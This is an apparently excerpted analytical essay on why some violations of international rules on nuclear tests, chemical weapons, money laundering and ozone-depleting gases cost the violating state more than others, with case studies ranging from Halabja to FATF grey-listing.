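India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not break it. But the plutonium came from a reactor that used American heavy water and that Canada had supplied on the understanding that India would use it only for peaceful purposes. Canada did not accept that a bomb could be peaceful, so it suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976.

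Other exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates limits on nuclear trade. The group later tightened those limits, and in 1992 it agreed to require inspections of all of a customer's nuclear facilities, which India would not accept. India tested nuclear devices again in 1998, this time openly as weapons, and the United States and Japan added economic sanctions. The United States lifted most of its sanctions within about three years.

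In September 2008, the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the group's main restriction. India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspection and to continue its pause in testing, but it kept its weapons and the reactors that supplied them. The Bush administration wanted a strong partner in Asia as China grew more powerful, and several exporters wanted to sell reactors. India could also say that it had not spread weapons technology to other countries. Even Canada resumed nuclear trade a few years later. But in 2016, China blocked India's bid to join the group.

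India was shut out of the nuclear market for 34 years, so its eventual pardon does little to weaken the original threat. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, a yearly loss that stops after 34 years has 97 per cent of the present value of one that lasts forever. Delaying the start of a penalty weakens it far more. The 17-year delay in the Soviet germ-weapons case reduced the loss by more than four-fifths. If India's leaders had foreseen all of this in 1974, they would probably have tested anyway, because the exclusion slowed their power programme but threatened neither their survival in office nor the country's security.

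The exemption matters more as an example to others. A government considering a bomb today can see that a large, useful country kept its weapons and eventually recovered most of its nuclear trade. A small or isolated country has less reason to expect the same.

### Proof, dependence and the prize

| Case | Proof | What it needed from others | What it stood to gain | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
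| Soviet germ weapons | Disputed until about 1990 | Arms treaties, later Western goodwill | A secret weapon | Private protests |
| Krasnoyarsk | Satellite images from 1983 | A treaty on long-range weapons | A cheaper warning radar | Embarrassment, some delay, the radar |
| North Korea | Inspectors' samples, then its own tests | Trade with China | Protection from attack | Broad sanctions, isolation |
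| Iran | Inspectors' findings, though intent is disputed | Oil sales, banking | The option of a bomb | Heavy sanctions, isolation, bombing |
| India | Its own announcement | Nuclear fuel and technology | A bomb and status | Decades of restricted nuclear trade |

Proof of a breach seems to be necessary for a serious loss, but it doesn't guarantee one. It is most useful for explaining the contrast between the two Soviet cases. It explains very little about why North Korea kept its weapons, since that breach was the least disputed of all. How much a state depended on other countries explains more there. Iran bargained in 2003 and 2015, when it wanted better relations with countries that could withhold something valuable, and the Soviet Union gave up the radar when it wanted a treaty. North Korea's main supplier was never prepared to cut it off completely.

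Of everything in the table that states gained by breaking the rules, the radar was worth the least, and it was the only one its owner gave up mainly to improve relations. North Korea's experience also suggests that nuclear weapons can protect a violator once it has them. The United States has bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, but not North Korea, which has dozens. North Korea's alliance with China and its artillery within range of Seoul also matter. But another government could easily conclude that the dangerous time is before the bomb is ready, which would give it a reason to work faster and hide the work better.

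These countries all went ahead, so they make political pressure look weaker than it is. In the 1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. The United States warned that the purchase would endanger their relationship, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976. In 1988, a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected and gave the United States evidence of a secret weapons programme. American officials then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor central to the programme. Both governments had powerful enemies and strong reasons to want a bomb, but they relied on the United States for their defence, and it confronted them before they had a weapon.

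## Why did some uses of chemical weapons cost more than others?

Chemical weapons allow a closer comparison than nuclear and biological weapons because Iraq, Syria and Russia all broke much the same ban and faced very different consequences. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of chemical weapons in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also forbids making and keeping them, and has its own inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Iraq gassed thousands of people in the 1980s and faced almost no consequences at the time, whereas Western governments expelled about 150 Russian diplomats in 2018 over an attack that killed one person.

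### Iraq in the 1980s

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. By mid-1982, Iran had driven the invaders out and was attacking Iraq with massed infantry. Iraq responded with mustard gas, which it used extensively from 1983, and later with nerve agents. Iran complained to the United Nations, but it had little support there after holding American embassy staff hostage.

*Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (Battle, 2003) includes declassified papers showing that by November 1983 American intelligence was reporting "almost daily" use of chemical weapons by Iraq. President Reagan's directive on the war that month did not mention them. His administration had decided that an Iranian victory would harm American interests, especially the supply of oil. In March 1984, the United States publicly condemned Iraq for using gas and stopped an American company from shipping Iraq an ingredient for making more.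 But the same statement criticized Iran for refusing to end the war. When reporters asked whether the finding that Iraq had used gas would affect the United States' growing ties with Iraq, the State Department's spokesperson said no. The two countries restored full diplomatic relations in November 1984.

Iran also drafted a UN resolution condemning Iraq. American diplomats had instructions to persuade friendly governments to take "no decision" on it. If that failed, the diplomats were to abstain. Nizar Hamdoon, an Iraqi diplomat, told the State Department that Iraq would prefer a statement by the Security Council's president, which carries less weight than a resolution, and that the statement should not name the country responsible. The council issued such a statement on 30 March, and according to a State Department memo, it contained "all three elements Hamdoon wanted".

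Two years later, UN specialists concluded unanimously that Iraqi forces had used gas many times. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1986) repeated this finding and strongly condemned the attacks. It also condemned the prolongation of the war, which Iran was refusing to end, and noted that Iraq was willing to stop fighting. The council never blamed Iraq by name in a resolution, as Asadzade (2024) points out in *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*.

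In March 1988, Iraq gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in the country's north, during a campaign against Kurdish rebels who had sided with Iran. Asadzade puts the dead at about 5,000, and other estimates range from 4,000 to 6,800. Iran rushed Western reporters to the town, and their footage was on television within days. Hiltermann (2003) reports in *America Didn't Seem to Mind Poison Gas* that the State Department told its diplomats to say Iran was partly to blame. He interviewed the people involved and concluded that the Pentagon had made up the claim.

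The United States had been trying for months to get the UN Security Council to impose an arms embargo on Iran for refusing a ceasefire. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* suggests that Washington may have blamed Iran to save that plan, which was unlikely to succeed while Iran was plainly the victim of Iraqi crimes. Seven weeks after the attack, the council met for barely five minutes and adopted *Resolution 612* (1988), in which it condemned the use of gas and said it "expects both sides to refrain" from it in future.

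The war ended in a ceasefire on 20 August. In a resolution six days later, reprinted by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the council promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used chemical weapons again. Iraqi forces were gassing Kurdish villages that same week, and the council did nothing.

The US Congress came closer to acting. In September, the Senate passed sanctions that included a ban on Iraqi oil, and the House of Representatives passed a milder version by 388 votes to 16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sanctions Over Iraq's Gas Use Die in Congress*, the Reagan administration objected that sanctions would disrupt talks meant to persuade Iraq to give up gas, farm groups wanted to keep their subsidised exports to Iraq, and oil companies opposed a boycott. The bill died in the last hours of the session, in a dispute between the two chambers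 over unrelated measures. *U.S. Diplomatic and Commercial Relationships with Iraq, 1980* (Hurd and Rangwala, 2000) reports that the next administration approved $1 billion in farm loan guarantees for Iraq in 1989, and suspended them only on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait.

By 1986, nobody at the UN could seriously doubt that Iraq was using gas, so the probabilities of detection and blame (*p* and *a* in the earlier worked example) were both close to 1. But hardly anyone was prepared to withdraw cooperation, so the yearly loss, *c*, was close to zero and the expected cost was tiny.

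Iraq's gain from using gas was also unusually large. Asadzade argues that gas helped Iraq retake the al-Faw peninsula in 36 hours and did much to make Iran accept the ceasefire. Iran's acting commander-in-chief, Hashemi Rafsanjani, said that after Halabja Iran could have done nothing to stop a similar attack on Tabriz, one of its largest cities. Even much greater outrage might not have deterred a government that was trying to avoid defeat.

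Pressure may have had some effect when Iraq was less desperate. A 1984 State Department paper said Iraq stopped using gas after a private American protest in November 1983 and resumed the following February, when it expected a major Iranian offensive. The department had an interest in showing that its protests worked, and a lull in the fighting could also explain the pause. But the pattern fits Guzman's view that reputation restrains governments until the temptation becomes too great. Two Senate staff members who interviewed Kurdish survivors in 1988 argued that Iraq had come to expect no reprisal because the world had failed to act (the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Probers See 'Genocide' in Iraq Gas Use*).

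### Syria: disarmament and strikes

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Obama warned that the use of chemical weapons would cross a "red line". On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The American government counted 1,429 dead, though other estimates were lower. UN inspectors were already in the city to investigate earlier reports of chemical attacks, and they confirmed the use of sarin within four weeks. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets.

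The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and prepared to bomb it. Britain's parliament voted against joining, and Obama asked Congress for approval that he seemed unlikely to get. Russia, Syria's most powerful ally, then proposed that Syria join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria agreed, and on 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution on destroying Syria's arsenal, as *A Legal "Red Line"?* recounts. By mid-2014, Syria had handed over the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

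Assad gave up most of a chemical arsenal that his family had built largely to deter Israel. This was a far heavier loss than anything Iraq suffered for gassing Iranians or Kurds. But Assad acted under threat of attack, so the case is better evidence for the effect of direct sanctions than for the effect of reputation. Russia's help spared him the threatened air strikes.

The Syrian government kept some of its chemical weapons and went on using gas, mostly chlorine, which is easier to explain away because it has many industrial uses. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it believed the attack had come from. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government that October, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. After another gas attack killed 43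 people at Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites they linked to the chemical weapons programme.

The 2017 strike did not stop the gas attacks. Reports of them became much rarer after the 2018 strikes, but by then the government had retaken most of the area around Damascus and had less use for gas. The attacks did not end entirely, and Syria's present envoy to the OPCW dates the last documented one to 5 December 2024, three days before Assad fell (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*).

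### Syria: suspension and return

The members of the OPCW voted in June 2018 to let its own staff name those responsible for attacks in Syria, because Russia could block any inquiry that depended on the Security Council. In April 2020, these investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. A year later, the members suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. Russia, China and Iran voted against. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the organisation's executive council or hold office. Newsday reports that no member had received this penalty before.

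The vote showed wide disapproval but did Assad little harm. The Arab League had suspended Syria in 2011 for violently repressing protests, and it readmitted Syria in May 2023, while the suspension imposed by the vote was still in force. Arab governments wanted Assad's help with refugees and with stopping drug smuggling, and his use of gas didn't stop them from dealing with him.

The rebels who overthrew Assad in December 2024 had good reason to cooperate with inspectors, since his chemical weapons had mostly killed people in areas the rebels held. By October 2025, the new government had agreed on legal protections for inspectors, and the OPCW (2025) welcomed its help. On 9 July 2026, the OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus, adopting a proposal sponsored by 67 states (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). In August, inspectors verified the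 destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad had never declared, the OPCW's director-general told members in November (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

Syria's rehabilitation in 19 months supports Brewster's argument that a new government can quickly repair a country's reputation when others blame the previous government rather than the country itself. The members also needed Syria's help to find the remaining weapons, which gave them a practical reason to rehabilitate it before that work was complete.

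### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed on a bench in Salisbury with his daughter Yulia. Someone had smeared his front door handle with Novichok, a type of Soviet-developed nerve agent. The Skripals survived, as did a police officer who was also poisoned. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison and gave it to her. British prosecutors have charged three men whom the police identified as Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denies involvement.

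Britain blamed Russia within eight days and expelled 23 diplomats, whom it described as undeclared intelligence officers. By the end of March, more than 20 other countries and NATO had also expelled Russian diplomats, bringing the total to about 150. The United States expelled 60. Russia replied by expelling a similar number of foreign diplomats. Almost all the governments that took part were European or close American allies. Austria, which wanted to keep good relations with Moscow, expelled nobody. At the OPCW in April, 15 members of the executive council voted against Russia's request for a joint investigation, 6 voted for it, and 17 abstained.

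The United States also imposed sanctions under a law that Congress passed in 1991, three years after its measures against Iraq failed. The law requires the president to penalise any government that uses chemical weapons, which makes it harder for an administration to shield a useful partner as the Reagan administration did.

There is little evidence that these losses changed Russia's behaviour. In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia, and the OPCW later confirmed that he had a Novichok-type agent in his blood. The United States has since accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. The OPCW has found riot-control gas, which the convention bans as a method of warfare, in samples from the Ukrainian front. Russia denies these accusations too. Nobody is known to have used a nerve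 agent in a Western country since 2018, but such attacks were always so rare that a gap of several years is only weak evidence of a change.

In November 2023, Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council for the first time in the organisation's history (The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023)). It received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed, followed by 56 the next year and 51 in 2025 (TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*). In November 2026, it failed to win a seat for the fourth time, with 46 votes (UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026)). These totals aren't strictly comparable, because Russia faced different rivals each time.

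The Salisbury poisoning can't have been the main reason for these defeats. Council members serve for two years, so Russia must have won re-election after the poisoning. It lost only after it invaded Ukraine. Ukraine won one of the three seats available in the 2023 vote. Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* attributed the result to both the invasion and Russia's breaches of the convention. Russia's envoy blames politics and complains that countries with shared military and political interests now hold more than a third of the seats (Telyashev (2026), in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*).

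### Allies, proof and victims

| Case | Victims | Violator's position | Who assigned blame | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1983–88 | Iranian soldiers and civilians, Iraqi Kurds | Useful to the United States | UN specialists, by March 1986 | Mild criticism |
| Syria, 2013 | Syrians in a rebel area | Hostile to the United States, under Russian protection | Western governments, within days | Most of its arsenal |
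| Syria, 2017–18 | Syrians in rebel areas | As in 2013, with Russian forces in the country | Western governments within days, inspectors later | Air strikes, then its OPCW vote |
| Russia, 2018 | An exile and bystanders in Britain | A nuclear power on bad terms with the West | Britain, within eight days | About 150 diplomats, some sanctions |

Independent proof had little to do with how severely governments reacted. UN specialists blamed Iraq for chemical attacks, yet it faced almost no consequences. Most of the expulsions of Russian diplomats over the Salisbury poisoning came more than two weeks before the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, and the OPCW never said who had used it. Britain's allies trusted British intelligence, or at least wanted to show solidarity.

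Neutral findings mattered more when a penalty needed support from countries outside the Western alliance. The OPCW's members suspended Syria four years after the attacks, and only once the organisation's own investigators had blamed the Syrian air force. A government that rushes to accuse can also fail to persuade others. In 2013, many British members of parliament were reluctant to rely on the case against Assad because they remembered the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons that had preceded the 2003 invasion.

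The number of victims explains even less. The attack on Halabja killed thousands of people, yet it drew a weaker response than the attack in Salisbury, which killed one. The Kurds of Halabja had no state of their own to demand a response, and the government that ruled them had carried out the attack. The Syrian government also gassed its own people at Ghouta. Iran could complain on behalf of its soldiers, but few governments wanted to help it. The Salisbury attack took place in Britain, a nuclear-armed NATO member with a permanent seat on the Security Council.

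An earlier poisoning in Britain suggests that the victim's location wasn't enough by itself to provoke a strong response. In 2006, Alexander Litvinenko, another former Russian intelligence officer, died in London after drinking tea laced with radioactive polonium. Britain expelled four Russian diplomats the following year, and its allies expelled none. Nerve agents carry a stronger stigma, which could explain some of the difference. But by 2018 Russia had also annexed Crimea, and Western governments were much more willing to punish it.

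The same shift happened to Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. In 2003, as Hiltermann notes, President George W. Bush cited the gassing of Iraq's own people when he called for the overthrow of Saddam Hussein. Relations between the two governments had changed in the 15 years since Halabja, though the facts about the attack were the same. This double standard depended more on interests than on the psychological bias Mercer describes, since American officials had known what Iraq did and had chosen to play it down.

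### Is there a taboo?

The political scientist Richard Price argues that chemical weapons carry a special stigma. *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995) traces how people came to see gas as illegitimate while accepting many other new weapons. Soon after Ghouta, Price (2013) argued that the attack had strengthened the taboo, because both sides in Syria denied using gas, there was a widespread outcry, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. His later review, *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2019), found that the norm was not eroding overall, despite serious violations.

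Denials are weak evidence for a taboo, because a government that fears being bombed will deny an attack whether or not it feels any stigma. Iraq's conduct in 1984 is stronger evidence. Iraq faced no serious threat of punishment, and its military openly boasted of having an "insecticide" for the invaders. Yet its diplomats made an effort to keep its name out of the UN statement. They seem to have thought that being named would hurt Iraq, even with Washington's protection.

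Critics of Price's view point to what governments failed to do. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that the strikes threatened after Ghouta never took place, that the Security Council could not agree on how to assign blame, and that most of those responsible seemed unlikely to face trial. In her book *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo*, Michelle Bentley argues that applying the taboo made the Syrian crisis worse. She objects, among other things, that it creates a false hierarchy in which killing people with gas matters more than killing them with bombs.

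The stronger reaction to gas than to conventional weapons is the best evidence that the taboo exists. By August 2013, the civil war had killed about 100,000 Syrians, nearly all of them with conventional weapons, and the United States had not threatened to bomb Assad for it. It made that threat after a gas attack at Ghouta, which killed far fewer people. Assad had the same allies and enemies before and after the attack, so alliances can't explain the change. Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, and he would have lost credibility and looked weak if he had ignored the attack. But he probably drew the line at gas partly because other governments and voters already regarded it as different.

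The comparison with Iraq supports the opposite conclusion. Reagan's administration also officially opposed chemical warfare, yet Iraq used gas for years. Iraq's weapon was the same as Syria's, but Iraq was useful to the United States. The American Legion (2013) argued that events in Syria would have gone very differently if Obama had played down the attacks as Reagan did, because a taboo survives only if someone upholds it. The two explanations are therefore more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. The taboo did not make governments punish a state they wanted to help, but it gave governments that were already hostile to Assad a reason to act that others found hard to oppose. Even Russia voted for his disarmament.

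A taboo might have its greatest effect on governments that never use gas, and most wars since 1925 have been fought without it. But gas is also a poor weapon against a prepared army, because soldiers can wear masks, the wind can blow the gas back on the side that released it, and it doesn't destroy equipment. Most of the researchers Asadzade describes see little strategic benefit in gas for these reasons, which alone may explain why many armies have avoided it. Iraq found gas effective against poorly protected infantry and unprotected civilians. Against such targets, the ban has to restrain a government that expects to gain from breaking it.

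## Does naming violators change their conduct or teach them to hide?

Iraq's effort to stay unnamed in the UN statement of 1984 suggests that governments expect being named to be harmful in itself. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of harm in a less violent field, the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body with 39 members, sets these rules. The political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* that FATF has no legally binding authority and, unlike the UN Security Council, cannot impose sanctions. But since 2010 it has regularly published a list of countries that fall short of its standards, and governments work hard to stay off it.

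### The grey list

FATF and its regional partners periodically send experts to grade each country's laws and how well they work in practice. Bad grades can lead to a closer review. Under FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, for example, a country qualifies for one if it fails or only partly meets 20 or more of FATF's 40 recommendations. It then has a year to improve before FATF can name it publicly. If it makes too little progress, FATF draws up an action plan with the government, which has to commit to it at a high political level. FATF then adds the country to its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", better known as the grey list, which it updates every February, June and October.

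FATF keeps a separate black list of the countries it considers most dangerous. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were still on it in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to require extra checks on business with Myanmar. The anti-corruption research centre U4 points out that FATF does not ask for sanctions or extra checks on grey-listed countries.

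FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, 2026, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*). Two years later, Monaco's reforms passed a preliminary review, but assessors still had to visit (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). On 30 October 2026, FATF removed Monaco from the list, along with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and put Vietnam on notice for reforming too slowly (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

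By October 2024, FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and territories and had removed 85 of them from its lists after they made reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit.

### Did the list change the law?

Morse studied how quickly governments passed strong laws against financing terrorists. About 20 countries had such a law in 2009, and more than 100 did six years later. In 2009 none of the countries that FATF listed had a strong law, compared with about 20 per cent of those it never listed. Morse found that almost all listed countries had one after 60 months, compared with about 25 per cent of unlisted countries. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, moved more slowly than many listed countries.

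These differences are very large, but Morse's comparison measures the combined effect of naming a country, giving it instructions and offering it a way off the list, not the effect of bad publicity alone. FATF picked the countries with the weakest laws, told each what to change, and kept checking until it had done so. Germany had no such plan to follow.

A government can also pass a law and then fail to enforce it. Morse says that terrorist attacks tend to be fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a strong law, but she accepts that a government worried about terrorism may also be taking other measures. There are no good figures for money laundering. The list very probably changed the laws governments passed, but its effect on crime is much less certain.

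### How much money does a listed country lose?

Kida and Paetzold (2021), two economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated how much foreign capital countries lose after grey-listing in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*. Their main analysis covered 81 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, of which FATF had grey-listed 28. Many things affect foreign investment, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating, so they started with 2,842 possible control variables and used a machine-learning method called lasso to keep only those that helped predict either the capital flows or the listing. They then compared inflows around the time of a listing with the inflows that the remaining variables predicted.

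Capital inflows fell by an estimated 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP on average around the time a country was listed. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows per quarter in that period. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. The estimate also depends on how many quarters around the listing are included, ranging from 4.8 per cent for the shortest period to 8.2 per cent for the longest.

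Kida and Paetzold give reasons for caution. Quarters around a listing make up only 0.7 per cent of their data. Inflows recovered after the initial drop, so the loss may be temporary. Money also began to leave the affected countries a few quarters before FATF announced the listing, perhaps because local investors already knew about the problems. Some of the list's apparent effect may therefore be a response to the weaknesses that put the country on it.

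A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* by Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) of the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller loss. It used data on 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, and found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. It also compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This comparison is better evidence for the effect of the list itself, because a country's underlying weaknesses are unlikely to get suddenly worse on publication day. But it leaves out anything investors did earlier because they expected the listing.

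Several older studies found little or no effect. An analysis of payment messages between banks, summarised by Kida and Paetzold, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that results on FATF's lists depend on which countries and listings researchers include, and with a larger sample the fall in bank lending can disappear. The loss is probably real for many countries, but 7.6 per cent looks too high for a typical one.

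Governments may still comply because they believe the higher figure. A finance minister who expects a listing to drive investors away has the same reason to reform even if that expectation is wrong. The effect would weaken if ministers noticed that listed neighbours were borrowing as easily as before.

### Why banks act on the list

Banks have their own reasons to care about the list. Regulators require them to verify customers' identities and check riskier customers more thoroughly, and fine banks that don't. Morse puts such fines at close to $2 billion in 2021, and notes that Standard Chartered had to pay $1.1 billion for money-laundering and sanctions breaches. But the rules don't tell banks exactly which customers are risky. FATF's list gives banks a simple answer that they can defend to a regulator.

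Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks put country ratings into automated compliance systems, which they typically update only when FATF publishes its decisions. A new listing can lead these banks to ask more questions about each payment, lower credit limits or close the accounts that the listed country's banks hold with them. Importers and families who receive money from relatives abroad face delays and higher fees.

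These losses lead companies in the listed country to lobby for reform. Morse describes local banks warning ministers who had barely heard of FATF. When FATF threatened to move the Philippines to a worse category, foreign bank lending to the country fell sharply, and companies that handled remittances pressed for new laws. Countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest. This fits the theory in Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that a list works when the body behind it is credible and the listed countries compete for capital. Iran and North Korea, whose banks had already lost most of their foreign business to sanctions, have stayed on the black list for years.

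Some of the loss is closer to a direct sanction than to a reputational cost. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) noted that the European Union and Britain used both of FATF's lists for their own purposes, although FATF did not ask for extra checks on every grey-listed country. Since British law changed on 30 June 2026, a listing has automatically required extra checks only if the country is on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). If British banks still become warier of newly grey-listed countries, that will be better evidence that being named matters by itself. A similar list for AI, which some researchers have proposed, would also work only if firms had something to lose by ignoring it.

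Banks may punish people who have done nothing wrong, because closing every account in a small, poor country can be cheaper than checking each customer. Morse says that Caribbean countries where four or five international banks once did business may now have only one, and that at times no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Trade that loses access to banks may move to cash, informal transfer networks or cryptocurrency, where regulators see less of it. Kida and Paetzold found signs of such a shift, though it was too small to explain most of the fall in inflows. In October 2024, FATF announced that it would generally stop giving priority to the poorest countries unless they posed a significant risk, and could give them two years to improve instead of one. It expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists (FATF 2024).

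### The return of a banned gas

Exposure seems to have changed conduct within about a year in the case of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys the ozone layer. Manufacturers once used it to make insulating foam, but the Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, apart from a few exempt uses. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. New production was the most likely explanation, but they could trace it only to eastern Asia.

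The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers and reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The following year, Rigby and colleagues used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to estimate that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody could trace the rest, because most other parts of the world had no station close enough.

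The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand companies in 2018 and said it had found CFC-11 at only a handful. But it also tightened its controls, and in 2020 a court jailed the head of a foam company for buying the gas. By then emissions had already fallen. Two studies published in 2021 found that global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 per cent, between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China fell back to where they had been before the rise.

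No government imposed trade sanctions over the gas, so embarrassment probably did much to prompt the Chinese government's response. But the government had an unusually easy way to repair its reputation. It could punish companies that had broken Chinese law to save money, and give up very little itself. Nobody has shown that national leaders approved of the violations. The companies had more reason to fear Chinese inspectors than foreign opinion. A government secretly making a weapon would have to give up its own project, and no higher authority could force it to.

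### When reporting is punished

A government that expects exposure to hurt it may also try to hide what it has done. Soviet leaders concealed their germ-weapons programme for years, and officials can behave similarly after accidents.

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities began to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat about 36 hours later, but did not tell other countries about the explosion. On the morning of 28 April, alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive material, which Swedish experts soon traced to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government issued a short statement about the accident that evening. Three days later, the May Day parade went ahead in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres from the reactor.

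Managers at the plant reported radiation readings that were far too low, partly because their instruments could not register the true levels and partly because they feared blame. Officials higher up wanted to avoid panic, and they had routinely kept earlier nuclear accidents secret. Because the warning was delayed, children went on drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed as children or teenagers, a large share of them probably due to the accident.

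That August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a much fuller account and won praise for their openness. But they put most of the blame on the reactor's operators and played down design faults that Soviet specialists already knew about. Admitting those faults would have raised doubts about every other reactor of the same type. So a government that benefits from confessing may still confess only the less damaging part.

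The disease later known as SARS appeared in China's Guangdong province in November 2002. *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (Yanzhong Huang, 2004) describes how secrecy rules discouraged doctors and local officials from discussing it. In January 2003, experts sent the provincial health bureau a report marked "top secret", and for three days nobody with the authority to open it was available. China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the outbreak only in February. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, where other guests caught the virus and took it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

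During the SARS outbreak, which killed 774 people worldwide, China's leaders were in the middle of a transfer of power and wanted to avoid alarming the public or investors. On 3 April, the health minister said Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that a single military hospital had 60. On 20 April, the government raised Beijing's total from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor.

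China's early silence about SARS did not clearly breach international rules, which then required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2005, WHO members adopted new rules that cover any potential international health emergency and let the organisation use information from unofficial sources. China also built an electronic disease-reporting system. But in January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus that resembled SARS. The dismissal of two senior officials in 2003 had not removed local officials' fear of being blamed for bad news.

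South Africa's experience shows that this fear can be reasonable. On 25 November 2021, its scientists announced that they had found a new variant of the coronavirus, which the WHO named Omicron the next day. Britain announced restrictions on flights from six southern African countries within hours. The European Union and the United States soon followed, against the WHO's advice. Dutch health officials later found the variant in samples taken before the South African announcement, so it had already reached Europe when the bans were announced. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

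The governments that closed their borders wanted to slow the virus, and did not accuse South Africa of breaking any rule. But the country lost tourists during its summer season because its laboratories were good enough to detect a new variant and its scientists reported it honestly. The scientists did not start hiding their results, and reported two more variants the following year. But they were free to publish, and a government that controls its laboratories more tightly could decide from the same events to hide its findings.

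### Can publicity weaken a rule?

Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicising a breach can encourage others to commit one. Governments often follow a rule partly because they think most others do. If they learn that cheating is more common than they thought, they may decide that the rule is failing and prepare to break it too. A government that wants to preserve the rule may therefore keep quiet about a breach it discovers. Carnegie and Carson support this with evidence on how the United States handled the spread of nuclear weapons.

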